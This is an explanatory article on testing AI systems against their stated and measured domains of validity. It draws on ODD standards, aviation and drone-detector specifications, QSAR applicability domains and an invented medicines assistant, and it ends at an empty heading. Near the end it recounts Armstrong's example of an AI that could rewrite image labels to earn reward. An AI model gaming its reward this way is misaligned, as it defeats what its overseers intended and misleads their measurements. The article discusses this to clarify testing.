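# Component and stress tests of AI systems at and beyond their domain of validity

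## What is being tested, and why at the limits

An AI system can be safe under some conditions and unsafe under others. A self-driving car may drive well on a dry motorway but badly on a snow-covered street, and a chatbot may answer questions about one country's tax rules correctly but make up another's. Engineers use component tests and stress tests to find out under which conditions a system is safe. In a component test, they examine one part of the system alone, or the whole system in the simplest situation where a failure could show. In a stress test, they make conditions harder than those the developer vouches for, or go outside them altogether, and record what the system does. Both practices are older than modern AI, and part of their vocabulary comes from people who built computer simulations in the 1970s and 1980s.

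### The claim and its domain

A claim's domain of validity is the set of conditions under which the claim holds. A condition can be anything about the system's use that might change its behaviour, such as the language of the request, the length of the conversation, the tools the system can operate, or whether the user is trying to make it fail. People often make claims without stating the domain. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a paper for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) complained that most assessments of algorithms audit a system's general properties without regard to where and how it will operate. She argued that this makes risk impossible to evaluate for general-purpose models, because they have too many possible uses. Car engineers already list a system's limits in what they call an operational design domain, and she proposed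 that AI developers do the same.

The stated domain of an AI system is the set of conditions under which its developer or deployer says people may rely on it. The measured domain is the set of conditions under which tests show that the system satisfies its safety property. A developer or deployer can state a domain without testing the system, and either domain can include conditions that the other leaves out.

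A safety property is a checkable statement of what the system must or must not do, with a tolerated failure rate. "The system behaves responsibly" does not qualify because two people could read the same output and disagree about whether the system had complied. Khlaaf warns that in safety engineering a requirement expresses what somebody wants the system to do, while safety concerns the harm the system may cause, including harm it causes while doing exactly what its designers intended. A list of safety properties copied from the product specification will therefore be incomplete.

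*Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) treats safety as an invariant, a goal that the system must always respect and never completes. A self-driving car, for example, must not collide with anything, whatever else it is doing. Checking even an absolute requirement like this means setting a tolerable failure rate. The article puts the rate needed for safety-critical tasks at around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation, or one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous running, and holds that AI components cannot currently reach it. Khlaaf lists the difficulty of setting a tolerable risk for machine-learning systems as one of two major obstacles to applying software safety methods to them.

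### Notation

Let c stand for a condition, or a combination of conditions. Let p(c) be the failure rate under c, meaning the probability that the system violates the safety property in a single trial there, and let t be the tolerance. The measured domain M is then every c at which p(c) is at most t:

M = { c : p(c) ≤ t }

Let p(c) be the system's failure rate under condition c, and let t be the highest acceptable failure rate. The set M contains the conditions for which testers have estimated p(c) from trials and found it to be at most t. If t is 0.001, a tested condition with a failure rate of 0.0004 belongs in M and one with a rate of 0.02 does not. An untested condition does not yet belong in M, however well the system might do there. A developer who publishes a stated domain D claims that p(c) ≤ t for every c in D.

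The failure rate depends on c because software fails under particular conditions. A single number for the whole system would be easier to read, but it would blend the conditions where the system is dependable with those where it nearly always fails. Hardware parts break more or less at random, so engineers can summarize their failures with a figure such as the mean time between failures. Software failures, as Khlaaf explains, are systematic, meaning that each has a definite cause in the design and recurs whenever the circumstances that trigger it recur. Machine-learning models' failures also depend on conditions, but the same input can produce different outputs, so p(c) can lie strictly between 0 and 1.

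### Four cases

Any condition is either inside or outside the stated domain, and the system is either within tolerance there or over it, which gives four cases.

| | Safe: p(c) ≤ t | Unsafe: p(c) > t |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** (c in D) | Sound claim | False claim |
| **Unstated** (c not in D) | Unclaimed margin | Rightly excluded condition |

Suppose a manufacturer states that its car can drive itself on motorways in dry weather or light rain. If the car stays within tolerance on a dry motorway, the claim is sound there. If it drifts out of its lane in light rain, the claim is false for light rain. The car may also cope with well-marked country roads, which the manufacturer never mentioned. This unclaimed margin is a useful buffer, but customers who could have used it miss out. Snow, where the car fails badly, is a rightly excluded condition, but excluding it on paper protects people only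 if something also keeps the car off snowy roads.

Different tests fill different cells of the table. A test inside the stated domain can reveal only a sound claim or a false one. Running the whole system in its simplest situation is usually a test of this kind. It is an efficient place to begin, because a failure at the easiest point of the stated domain refutes the claim, though a pass supports the claim only at that point. Testing one part alone does not fill any cell, since p(c) describes the whole system, but it can show which part to suspect.

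Stress tests go outside the stated domain D, where a pass shows margin the developer did not claim and a failure shows a condition the developer was right to exclude. A failure therefore does not by itself make the developer's claim false, and a report that a system "failed a stress test" means little until the reader knows where the stated domain ended. To see all four cases, a tester needs a boundary sweep, a series of tests that changes one condition in steps, starting well inside the stated domain and continuing past its edge.

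### Benchmarks and red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule, used to compare systems. Its result is usually an average, which depends on how many of the tasks come from each condition. In an invented benchmark of 1,000 questions, a system answers all 980 ordinary ones safely and fails on 10 of the 20 that come from a rare condition. The overall failure rate is 1%, but p(c) in the rare condition is about 50%. If that condition lies in the stated domain, the average has hidden a false claim. Breaking down the same results by condition would have exposed it, so the fault is more in the benchmark's design and reporting than in its questions.

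Red teaming is harder to separate from stress testing, partly because the term's meaning has changed. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to find out whether its people can detect it and respond. In AI, Khlaaf observed, the term had come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs and updating the model afterwards. In her view, such work explores what harm a model might do but does not measure how ready the model is to withstand an attacker. She wrote that the technique wanted in two published examples was probably "boundary or stress testing", which tries edge cases and unusual inputs to find unknown ways of failing. Two examples from early 2023 cannot show what developers do in general, but her concern about the word applies more widely. Readers may associate a term borrowed from security with rigour, and credit a system with a resilience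 that nobody has tested.

A stress tester chooses the conditions beforehand, runs the system repeatedly at each, and records both passes and failures, which gives an estimate of p(c). A red teamer instead tries whatever seems likely to produce a failure. This is an efficient way to find false claims, but the fraction of attempts that succeed is not the failure rate ordinary users would see, because the attempts were aimed at weaknesses. When a red team finds nothing, that result depends heavily on how skilled the team was and how long it had.

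The two overlap in one case, when a developer's stated domain includes users who are trying to make the system fail. Including them makes the claim much stronger, and testing it requires someone to play the attacker.

### Where the ideas come from

Modellers met the problem of domains early, because people tend to take a simulation that works for one purpose and use it for another. A committee of the Society for Computer Simulation set out to standardise the vocabulary. Its report, *Terminology for model credibility* (Schlesinger, Crosbie and colleagues, 1979), distinguished two domains. The "domain of intended application" covers the conditions under which the model, as a set of equations or a verbal description, is supposed to match reality. The "domain of applicability" covers the conditions under which people have tested the computer program that implements the model, compared it with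 reality as far as they could, and judged it suitable for use. These are close precursors of the stated and the measured domain. The committee also distinguished the agreement with reality that a modeller expects from the agreement that tests demonstrate, much as t differs from p(c). It wanted every model's documentation to give the domain of applicability and discuss whether the tests were adequate.

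The parallel with simulations is limited because a chatbot, unlike a simulation, mostly has no reality to match, so testers have to judge it against the safety property instead.

A year later Jay Forrester and Peter Senge published a set of 17 tests for system dynamics models, which are simulations of stocks, flows and feedback loops. Sterman (1983), in *Appropriate Summary Statistics for Evaluating the Historical Fit of System Dynamics Models*, drew on that set for a table that phrases each test as a question. The extreme-conditions test checks whether each equation, taken singly, still makes sense when its inputs take extreme values. A companion test checks whether the whole model still behaves properly under extreme policies or inputs. A course exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare includes a small version of the equation-level test. In a model of a tea shop, sales equal demand, which works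 as long as there is tea in stock. When the stock reaches zero, the model keeps recording sales until the student corrects it.

Anyone would soon notice that flaw, but others survive a close comparison with real data. Barlas's *Tests of Model Behavior That Can Detect Structural Flaws* demonstrates this with a simulated epidemic. Barlas wrote the epidemic's equations, treated it as the real world, and then built models of it with deliberate mistakes. One model left out births and replaced them with a constant inflow of about 23 people a month. Under ordinary conditions, its curve of recognisable cases matched the "real" one about as closely as two runs of the simulated epidemic with different random numbers matched each other. The model also passed a sensitivity test, which compares how strongly the model and the real system react to changes in their parameters.

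Then Barlas set the average recovery time to a million months, so that in effect nobody recovered. Cases shot up in both the simulated world and the flawed model. In the simulated world they then declined steadily, because the sick had no children and eventually died. In the flawed model they kept drifting upwards, because the 23 newcomers arrived every month however the disease affected everyone else. Ordinary data had not exposed this mistake because births in it never moved far enough from their usual level. Sterman had already pointed out that a good fit to past data is necessary but proves little, since a modeller can fit any data set as closely as required. Barlas knew the right answer, but outside a laboratory, as the paper concedes, the analyst has to work out from theory and expert opinion how the real system would behave at an extreme no one has seen.

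Extreme tests can also map a model's domain of validity. In *The Case for Thoroughly Testing Complex System Dynamics Models*, Wakeland and Hoarfrost (2005) argued that modellers should test well beyond a model's design limits to learn where it is useful. Changing one parameter at a time, they found the ranges within which a published model of pressure inside the skull after a brain injury behaved reliably. It did so with vein resistance between 0.80 and 1.75 times its normal value, and with capillary elasticity between zero and 34.5 times its normal value. The work took nine hours, compared with 37 for a conventional sensitivity analysis, and they rated it more useful, though the ratings were their own and covered a single model. The ranges also do not show what happens when two parameters change together.

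### What a test can settle

The developer claims that p(c) ≤ t for every condition c in the stated domain D, so a single condition where p(c) exceeds t refutes the claim. Testers cannot prove it, because there are too many conditions to test and any finite number of trials at each one leaves some doubt about p(c). Ten factors with five levels each make 9,765,625 combinations.

Testing can refute a claim that a system's failure rate is no higher than a tolerance t, but it cannot prove the claim. If t is zero, one genuine failure is enough to refute it. If t is above zero, one failure may be among those the tolerance allows, so the tester must run enough trials to show that the rate is above t. A failure may also come from the software around the system instead of the system itself, which is one of several ways a test can mislead.

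Sifakis points out that people trust conventional systems because of their provable properties and known limits, and describes AI systems as opaque and empirical by comparison. Mathematical proof about a program works from its design, but Khlaaf notes that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Most of the evidence about AI systems therefore has to come from tests. Modellers had settled for relying on tests decades earlier. Sterman cites an earlier book's claim that nobody has ever thoroughly validated a model or ever will, and recommends thinking in terms of confidence, which builds up over many different tests.

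Another thousand successes on the dry motorway add very little support for the claim, because almost everyone expected them. A hundred successes in the heaviest rain the manufacturer says the system can handle add more, because the system would probably have failed there if the claim were false. A failure outside the stated domain cannot refute the claim directly, but it can expose a defect that is also present inside, as the missing births were. The tester can then look for conditions in D where the same defect does damage.

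## Writing down the conditions a system is meant for

To test a developer's claim, a tester has to be able to tell whether a given condition is inside the stated domain D. "Suitable for everyday use" is too vague for that, just as "behaves responsibly" is too vague for a safety property. "Conversations in English of up to 20 turns" is much better, although someone still has to define a turn. Engineers working on cars and aircraft have spent years learning to write descriptions this precise, and most of their method applies to other AI systems.

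### Where a car may drive itself

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defined the car industry's term "operational design domain", or ODD, in J3016, a classification of driving automation. A car's ODD can limit its automated driving to certain types of road, regions, weather and times of day. The classification runs from level 0, where a person does all the driving, to level 5, where the car could drive itself anywhere. At level 3, the car drives itself within its ODD, but a person has to take over when it signals. At level 4, nobody has to take over within the ODD.

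The international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) specifies how to write down an operational design domain (ODD). The format is hierarchical, so a broad heading such as weather can branch into rain, and rain into rates of rainfall. With shared headings, a regulator can compare two manufacturers' cars, and a city considering a trial can check whether its streets fall inside a car's ODD. The standard applies mainly to levels 3 and 4, since a level 5 car has an unlimited ODD.

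The ISO standard does not cover the basic procedures for testing an ODD's attributes or the requirements for monitoring them on the road, so an ODD can comply fully with the standard and still be untested.

### From the aircraft to the model

An ODD for a whole vehicle does not specify the conditions that each AI component has to handle. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) worked out how to derive a machine-learning model's domain from that of the aircraft it is part of. They start from the operational domain, which is all the foreseeable conditions in which the aircraft has to do its job. Engineers then allocate some or all of that domain to each subsystem, which gets its own ODD. The lowest level is the machine-learning constituent, their term for the model together with the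 software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. The model's ODD can be smaller than the constituent's.

They sort the conditions into three groups. Environmental parameters, such as wind and air temperature, describe the world outside the aircraft. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch, describe what the aircraft is doing. System health parameters specify whether the system must keep working when, for example, a sensor fails. Software developers could easily overlook system health, but a chatbot whose search tool has stopped responding is operating under a different condition from one whose tool works.

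One worked example is a component used during take-off. Its domain covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, and speeds from zero to Mach 0.4 (40% of the local speed of sound). The engineers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. Between −1,300 feet and sea level, the component still has to work but the model must not receive any inputs, so something else in the component has to handle those take-offs.

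The same example shows two ways of getting a domain wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the engineers either excluded them on purpose without saying so or forgot them, and a reader cannot tell which from the numbers. If the engineers forgot them, they can simply raise the limit to about Mach 0.5 and collect the data.

The other mistake, leaving out a parameter, is harder to notice. The speed of sound rises with air temperature, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. A model that receives only altitude and Mach number, and was trained on flights in cooler air, may respond wrongly to inputs that look ordinary. Adjusting the ranges of those two parameters does not help, because the missing parameter is temperature. A monitor that checks only altitude and Mach number would not raise an alarm either. Kaakai and colleagues conclude that engineers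 have to put their effort into identifying the right parameters during development. Their flight envelope is only an illustration, and they present no trial showing that teams write better specifications with the method than without it.

### Making the description testable

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) applies much the same approach to a real product, a camera and radar system that detects drones entering sensitive areas. The paper is useful because it covers the whole process, including some parts that had untidy results.

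The first step was to identify the attributes. Experts described scenarios in which the system would have to work. In one of them, a drone 50 centimetres wide approaches in a straight line from 450 metres away, at one metre per second, over a built-up area at 2 pm on a clear winter's day. Each detail in a scenario suggests an attribute, such as the size of the drone, its distance, the surroundings or the light. An attribute that appears in none of the scenarios will probably be missing from the domain.

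Each attribute then needs a range, which can be a set of numbers or a list of permitted values. For the drone detector, the ranges include:

- drones with two or four rotors, between 0.5 and 1 metre across
- urban, suburban or rural surroundings
- times from 6 am to 10 pm
- light from sunny to slightly cloudy

Ranges that are sensible one at a time can allow combinations that are not. Taken separately, the last two in the list permit a sunny 10 pm in December. In the aviation example, zero speed and 15,000 feet are both within range, but an aircraft cannot start its take-off there because no runway is that high. The specification should therefore name the combinations it excludes. If R₁ to Rₙ are the ranges of the n attributes and X is the set of excluded combinations, the stated domain is

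D = (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ) \ X

D contains every combination of one value from each range, except those excluded by X. Writing out X matters for dangerous combinations as well as impossible ones. A distant aeroplane can look like a nearby drone, so Belcaid and colleagues suggest forbidding customers to install the detector near airports. Installers can follow that rule, whereas telling the system to ignore aeroplanes would assume that it can distinguish them from drones, which is in doubt.

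Finally, the developer attaches a safety property and a tolerance. Belcaid and colleagues require the model to classify at least 90% of objects correctly in the two nearer parts of the surveillance area and at least 80% in the farthest. The tolerance can therefore vary with the condition, and the claim then becomes p(c) ≤ t(c) for every c in D. Accuracy does not distinguish missed drones from false alarms, so they also limited each separately to less than 20%.

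The model takes pixels as input, so the team still had to translate descriptions such as "a slightly cloudy afternoon" into properties of images, such as brightness and the size and position of objects. Doing so revealed a fault in their data. The specification had drones appearing evenly across the image, but in 70% of cases the object was in a narrow area at the centre. A model trained on those images might have learned to favour the centre and missed drones coming in from the side. The team made new images with the objects moved around, and the final dataset was more than three times the size of the original.

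A language model likewise receives text without direct evidence of who typed it. A developer can reasonably state the condition "the user is an adult", but must also say how anyone would know that it holds, for instance because people must prove their age to open an account.

### How often each condition occurs

A list of ranges doesn't show which conditions are common and which are rare. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, proposed adding frequencies. In their example, a car's cameras operate on fine days 40% of the time, on fine nights 30%, on rainy days 20% and on rainy nights 10%. Each condition also has its own required performance. By day the system must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, because there are many pedestrians, while at night it must recognise 85% of both.

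*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows what can go wrong when a description of the intended conditions omits how often each one occurs. In its example, a developer promises a German customer that an image classifier will tell cats from dogs correctly 90% of the time. The classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester checks it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94% accuracy. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Neither tester has made an error, but they disagree about whether the developer has kept the promise. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and at that ratio the accuracy is 90.7%.

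In the notation used so far, let w(c) be the exposure, the share of real use that takes place under condition c. The overall failure rate is then

P = Σ w(c) · p(c)

where the sum runs over all the conditions in the domain. For the classifier, this is 4/7 × 5% + 3/7 × 15%, or about 9.3%.

Finding w(c) is difficult. An ODD with many attributes has far too many combinations for anyone to look up the frequency of each, and the attributes depend on one another, as hot days do on the season. In Wiesbrock's method, people supply only the frequencies of single attributes and simple functions that describe how one attribute affects another. Algorithms then calculate a probability for every combination. He calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology, where an ontology is a structured description of the things in a domain and their properties. His main example is an automatic train, with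 weather, track, signals and road crossings.

A customer could use such a model as a requirements document. "90% accurate" has a definite meaning once the customer and the developer have agreed which conditions the system will face and how often. Wiesbrock also cites earlier experiments in which even a rough statistical model gave better results than combinatorial testing, which picks test cases to cover combinations of values regardless of how common they are. Those experiments used a simple example, so they are weak evidence about trains.

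Even with the right frequencies, P can look acceptable when the system fails too often in one condition, as the benchmark average did earlier. In Wiesbrock's example, a train is allowed to miss a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million, which is 200 times as often. If the groups are equally large, the average is roughly the permitted rate. He concludes that the system has to meet the limit for each group separately. The average is also unreliable when users are trying to make a system fail, since they will seek out the conditions where it is weak, however rare those are in ordinary use. Also, before a product is launched, w(c) is mostly guesswork.

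### Models on sale for almost any purpose

The developer of a general-purpose language model is in much the same position as the maker of a level 5 car. The model is on offer for nearly everything, so there is no obvious list of limits to write down. Khlaaf, whose complaint about assessments without a domain came up earlier, drew up a set of headings to make the task more manageable:

| Category | What to record |
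|---|---|
| Application | The field of use, such as health, law, finance or defence |
| Users and agents | End users, people about whom the model makes judgements, data labellers, and anyone who oversees the output |
| Vector | Where harm could enter or spread, such as sensors, data, the model, the surrounding software or the interface |
| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, language, pregnancy, race and others |
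| Assets | Data, computing power, money, staff and equipment that need protection |

Assessors go through combinations of the categories and ask what could go wrong in them. Khlaaf's example is a skin cancer classifier. The application is health, the vector is the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. If the training images include too few people with darker skin, the classifier may miss cancers in those patients. She rates this hazard's severity as critical and its likelihood as probable. Under users and agents, she lists nine roles that a human overseer might have, since "a human is in the loop" does not specify what the human is there to do.

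The headings are a good way to find hazards, but they do not define a domain on their own. "Language", for example, specifies a condition only once someone adds a value such as "English". Assets are mostly things to protect, rather than conditions a tester could vary, such as the weather. Conversation length could matter a great deal for a chatbot but has no heading, though Khlaaf encourages organisations to add their own.

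Khlaaf argues that anyone who wants to use a model in several fields should assess the risks of each intended use separately, even where the same risk appears in all of them, because its causes and consequences may differ. A developer might object that general-purpose models have no natural domain, because their users decide what to do with them and any list of uses would be out of date within weeks. Khlaaf's answer is that nobody has to assess the general case. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for approving "generic" vehicles.

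This works well for a hospital or bank that is putting a model to a known use, but less well for a developer that sells access to thousands of customers or publishes the model for anyone to download. That developer can assess the uses it intends, but someone else may choose a use that nobody has assessed. Khlaaf's approach at least makes it clear that there is no claim to rely on for that use.

Developers commonly describe a model in a model card or system card, which also reports some of its test results. Two cards from 2024 show how much the stated limits can vary in precision. In its card for Llama 3.1, Meta listed eight supported languages and put the use of any others out of scope, so a tester could tell which languages the domain included. In its card for Claude 3, Anthropic advised against relying on the models alone in high-stakes situations where a wrong answer could cause harm,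 but left testers to decide which situations those were. Neither limit came with a tolerated failure rate, so a tester who wanted to check the claims would have had to choose one, and the developer could then have disputed it.

### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to work from the system's "intended purpose". This is the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising. A company that lists careful limits in its manual but advertises the product for everything may therefore widen its stated domain.

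Providers also have to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that could result from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. A provider that writes "not for children" in the manual is still responsible if children will predictably use the product. The law therefore applies to some of the conditions the developer never claimed, which are the bottom row of the four cases set out earlier.

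These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as machinery.

The main reference in the United States is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its recommendations are in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), and several match the steps above. The *AI RMF Core* recommends that organisations document a system's intended purposes, users and settings, specify the scope of its application, and decide how much risk they will tolerate. It also recommends that they demonstrate the system's performance under conditions similar to deployment conditions, and document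 how far its results generalise beyond development conditions.

NIST also says the organisation should show that the system can "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". In the playbook that accompanies the framework, NIST suggests stress-testing systems under likely scenarios and beyond their known limitations. An organisation can show that a system fails safely outside its limits only if it first says where those limits are, so the recommendation depends on specific documentation. NIST prescribes no format for the documentation, and a vague paragraph could pass.

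The framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, none of which bears directly on these passages. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that NIST has also drafted a method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives. This method is closer to Khlaaf's separate assessment for each use than to a single test for everyone.

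### An invented medicines assistant

Suppose a company builds an assistant that answers the public's questions about medicines. The assistant is invented, and so are all the figures about it. It consists of a general-purpose language model with access to the national formulary, an official reference work that lists medicines and their recommended doses. The company states the domain as follows:

| Attribute | Stated range |
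|---|---|
| Language | English |
| People | Adults asking about medicines for adults |
| Length | Up to 20 turns, a turn being one message from the user and the reply to it |
| Tools | National formulary available throughout |

The company excludes no combinations, so the claim covers the twentieth turn of a complicated conversation as fully as the first turn of a simple one. The last row is a system health parameter, like those aircraft engineers use. If the formulary goes offline, the assistant is outside its domain, though the user may not notice.

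The safety property is that the assistant must give only doses that the formulary supports for the medicine, purpose and patient under discussion. The tolerance is 1% of conversations, so t = 0.01. Each conversation is one trial, and a conversation with one or more unsupported doses counts as one failure.

Counting conversations rather than replies makes the claim much stricter. If each reply independently had a 1% chance of containing an unsupported dose, a conversation of 20 replies would have a probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of containing at least one. Even so, 1% is a generous tolerance for a product that gives out doses. The claim would allow 100 in 10,000 conversations to contain an unsupported dose, and a real company would probably want a far lower figure.

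An assistant that refused every question would never violate the safety property. The company therefore needs a separate requirement for usefulness, or its developers could meet the tolerance by making the product useless.

Checking the table against Khlaaf's protected characteristics also shows that it doesn't exclude pregnant women. The claim therefore covers them, and the formulary will give different advice in pregnancy for some medicines. The company has to either test those conversations or rule them out in writing. A mother asking about her six-year-old's cough medicine is outside the domain because the patient is a child, but the company should expect users like her.

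## Finding limits that nobody has written down

Many developers never write down the conditions their system is meant to work under, and those who do will still leave out conditions nobody thought of. The company behind the hypothetical medicines assistant listed its conditions in a table, for example, but the table sets no limit on the length of a single message. A system with unwritten limits still has an implicit domain, made up of the conditions its developers happened to train and test it under, and an auditor can recover that domain from the developers' records.

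### Auditing the training and the tests

The auditor needs two sets of records: the examples developers used to teach the system to behave safely, and the tests they used to check that it does. For each example and each test, the auditor notes:

- the language
- the length of the messages
- the number of turns
- the tools, and whether they were working
- who the user appeared to be
- the prompts, meaning both the wording of the request and the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to the model

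Full transcripts are much better than summaries for this. "5,000 multi-turn safety tests" could mean 4,990 tests with two turns and ten with more.

The auditor then treats any absent condition as unsupported until someone tests it. "Unsupported" means only that the condition is not yet in the measured domain M, and the system may still be safe there. A condition that appears in the training examples but in none of the tests is also unsupported, because although the developers have some reason to hope that the training worked, they haven't checked.

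Suppose an audit of the medicines assistant's safety tests finds the following:

| Attribute | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Fluent English | English with many mistakes |
| People | Adults asking for themselves | Pregnant women, and people asking for another adult |
| Message length | Up to 150 words | Pasted hospital letters |
| Turns | 1 to 10 | 11 to 20 |
| Tools | Formulary working | Formulary offline |
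| System prompt | The March version | The current version |

The offline formulary is the only absent condition outside the stated domain. The company has no evidence for its claim to cover the others. People seldom think of the system prompt, in the last row, as a condition, yet a company may rewrite it every few weeks and keep quoting the old results.

Checking attributes one at a time can miss a gap. The tests may include ten-turn conversations and messages of 150 words, but no ten-turn conversation with messages that long. If the auditor records each test on its own row, a spreadsheet can count how many tests cover each combination. Six attributes make only 15 pairs, so checking every pair is practical even when checking every full combination is not.

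Exposure shows which gaps to fill first. Suppose the tests put the failure rate at 0.5% for conversations of up to ten turns, and 12% of the conversations in a pilot are longer than that. The overall failure rate P could then be anywhere from 0.44% (0.88 × 0.5%), if the longer conversations never fail, to 12.44%, if they always do. The tests don't rule out the higher figure, though nobody expects it, and it is well above the tolerance of 1%.

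### How chemists do it

Chemists have the best-developed formal method for working out a model's domain of validity from data. They use statistical models to predict properties such as toxicity from a molecule's structure, a technique called quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) modelling. The model represents each molecule by a few numbers, called descriptors, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. Under OECD guidance, a QSAR model is valid for regulatory purposes only if its developers clearly define its applicability domain, the range of molecules for which its predictions are reliable. Chemists usually derive this range from the training molecules, because a model tends to predict better between known cases than beyond them.

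There is no agreed way to draw the boundary. Range methods accept a new molecule if each of its descriptors lies between the lowest and highest values in the training data. They are easy to apply, but they can accept combinations of values that no training molecule has. For example, even if all the heavy molecules in the training data dissolve well in fat, a range method can accept a heavy one that does not. Distance methods measure how far the new molecule is from the centre of the training data, or from the nearest training molecules. Density methods estimate how crowded the training data are around the new molecule and reject it if the area is too sparse. They can find gaps in the middle of the data, but they need many more molecules.

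A widely used distance measure is leverage:

h = x′(X′X)⁻¹x

Here x is a column containing the new molecule's descriptors, with a 1 at the top for the model's constant term. X is a table with one row of such numbers per training molecule, and the prime mark means swapping rows and columns. The usual warning level is 3k/n, where k is the number of columns in X and n is the number of training molecules. This is three times the average leverage of the training molecules, which is always k/n.

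Take an invented model with a single descriptor, fat-solubility, and eight training molecules whose values are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4. X has two columns, so the warning level is 3 × 2/8 = 0.75. The eight values add up to 20 and their squares to 60, which gives

X′X = [8, 20; 20, 60]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Inverting this and multiplying out, the leverage of a new molecule with fat-solubility z is

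h = (60 − 40z + 8z²) / 80

| Fat-solubility z | Within the training range of 1 to 4? | Leverage h | Below the warning level of 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 0.15 | Yes |
| 4.5 | No | 0.525 | Yes |
| 6 | No | 1.35 | No |

The two methods give different results for the molecule at 4.5. Leverage allows a margin around the training data and reaches the warning level at 0 and 5, while the range method stops at 1 and 4. Neither boundary comes from measured errors. If toxicity follows a straight line, the uncertainty in the fitted line grows with the square root of the leverage, h, so it is three times as large at 6 as at 3. If the true relationship bends at 4.2, the leverage at 4.5 will be the same, but the prediction may be badly wrong.

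Leverage can also miss a gap in the data. Suppose four of the training molecules had a fat-solubility of 1 and the other four had 4. A new molecule at 2.5 would have the lowest possible leverage, 0.125, because it is at the exact centre of the data, even though no training molecule is near it. A density method could detect this gap, but no method based on descriptors can reveal that a descriptor is missing, as temperature was when the aircraft engineers left it out.

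Some chemists train several models and distrust a prediction when the models disagree. In a comparison using models that predict toxicity to a pond microbe, such disagreement was the most reliable guide to the applicability domain.

### Why distance is a weaker guide for language models

An outside auditor usually can't calculate how far an input is from a language model's training data, because developers often do not disclose the data. Having the data would not solve the problem, because they are so vast that almost any ordinary question has close neighbours in them, and a small difference in wording can matter a great deal. For example, "500 micrograms" and "500 milligrams" look very similar, but one dose is a thousand times the other. Text also lacks the short list of descriptors that a QSAR model has, which chemists chose for their bearing on the property being predicted. Engineers can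 turn sentences into long strings of numbers and measure the distance between those, but that distance may reflect the topic more than the risk.

The distance also depends on which training data it is measured from. A model learns most of its knowledge of language from general text and much of its safe behaviour from a far smaller set of examples. It may have read millions of pages of Welsh but seen no Welsh examples of when to refuse. Its fluent Welsh might then lead people to trust it, although nobody had trained or tested its safety in that language. The audit therefore concentrates on the safety training and safety tests. Developers have records of both and could reasonably use distance from them to decide what to test next, though a short distance would not replace the test.

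Comparing predictions carries over better. A tester can ask the model the same question several times in different words and look for disagreement. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because a model can give the same wrong dose every time.

### When the rule stops making sense

Even after an audit identifies a missing condition and someone tests it, they sometimes can't tell whether the system passed, because the rule has no clear meaning under that condition. People state rules in terms of features that normally occur together, and under new conditions those features may no longer do so. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls this "model splintering".

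In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong described to Filan an AI that learns from pictures of people. Each smiling person's picture has the word "happy" written on it, each of the others has "sad", and the AI earns a reward for happy pictures. As long as the faces and the words match, it makes no difference which of them the reward is for. Then the AI gains the ability to change the text, so it can write "happy" on a picture of an unsmiling person. Most people would say that the reward should depend on the face, but the training pictures don't show whether it is for the face or the word. Armstrong and his colleagues published a benchmark for this kind of problem, in which the AI has to recognise that the features no longer match and generate several candidates for what the reward could mean.

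The medicines assistant could have the same problem. Its safety property requires it to give only doses the formulary supports. While it only writes text, giving a dose means stating one. If the company connects it to a pharmacy's ordering system, it could order a box of tablets without mentioning a dose. The company would have to decide whether that counts as giving a dose. Until it does, p(c) is undefined in that condition, however many tests are run.

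One objection is that this is only ordinary distribution shift, in which a system meets conditions that differ from its training. Filan asked whether the idea was meant for discoveries about how the world works or also for going somewhere slightly different. Armstrong replied that these cases are all on a continuum. One end is a car in a new colour, which is plainly still a car. The other end is a change in the basic categories people use to describe the world, where it may be quite unclear how to extend the old concept.

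This concedes much of the objection, since splintering is then an extreme form of distribution shift rather than a separate phenomenon. The distinction is still useful to a tester. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may call a white cat a dog, but everyone knows the right answer, so the developer can add white cats to the training and the tests. In the happy-picture case, someone has to choose between meanings before anyone can label the new examples. The AI may already have learned one of the meanings, a problem related to underspecification. Armstrong also has a mathematical version of the idea, but he told Filan he did not know whether it was useful except as a tool for thinking.

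### Long conversations with ChatGPT

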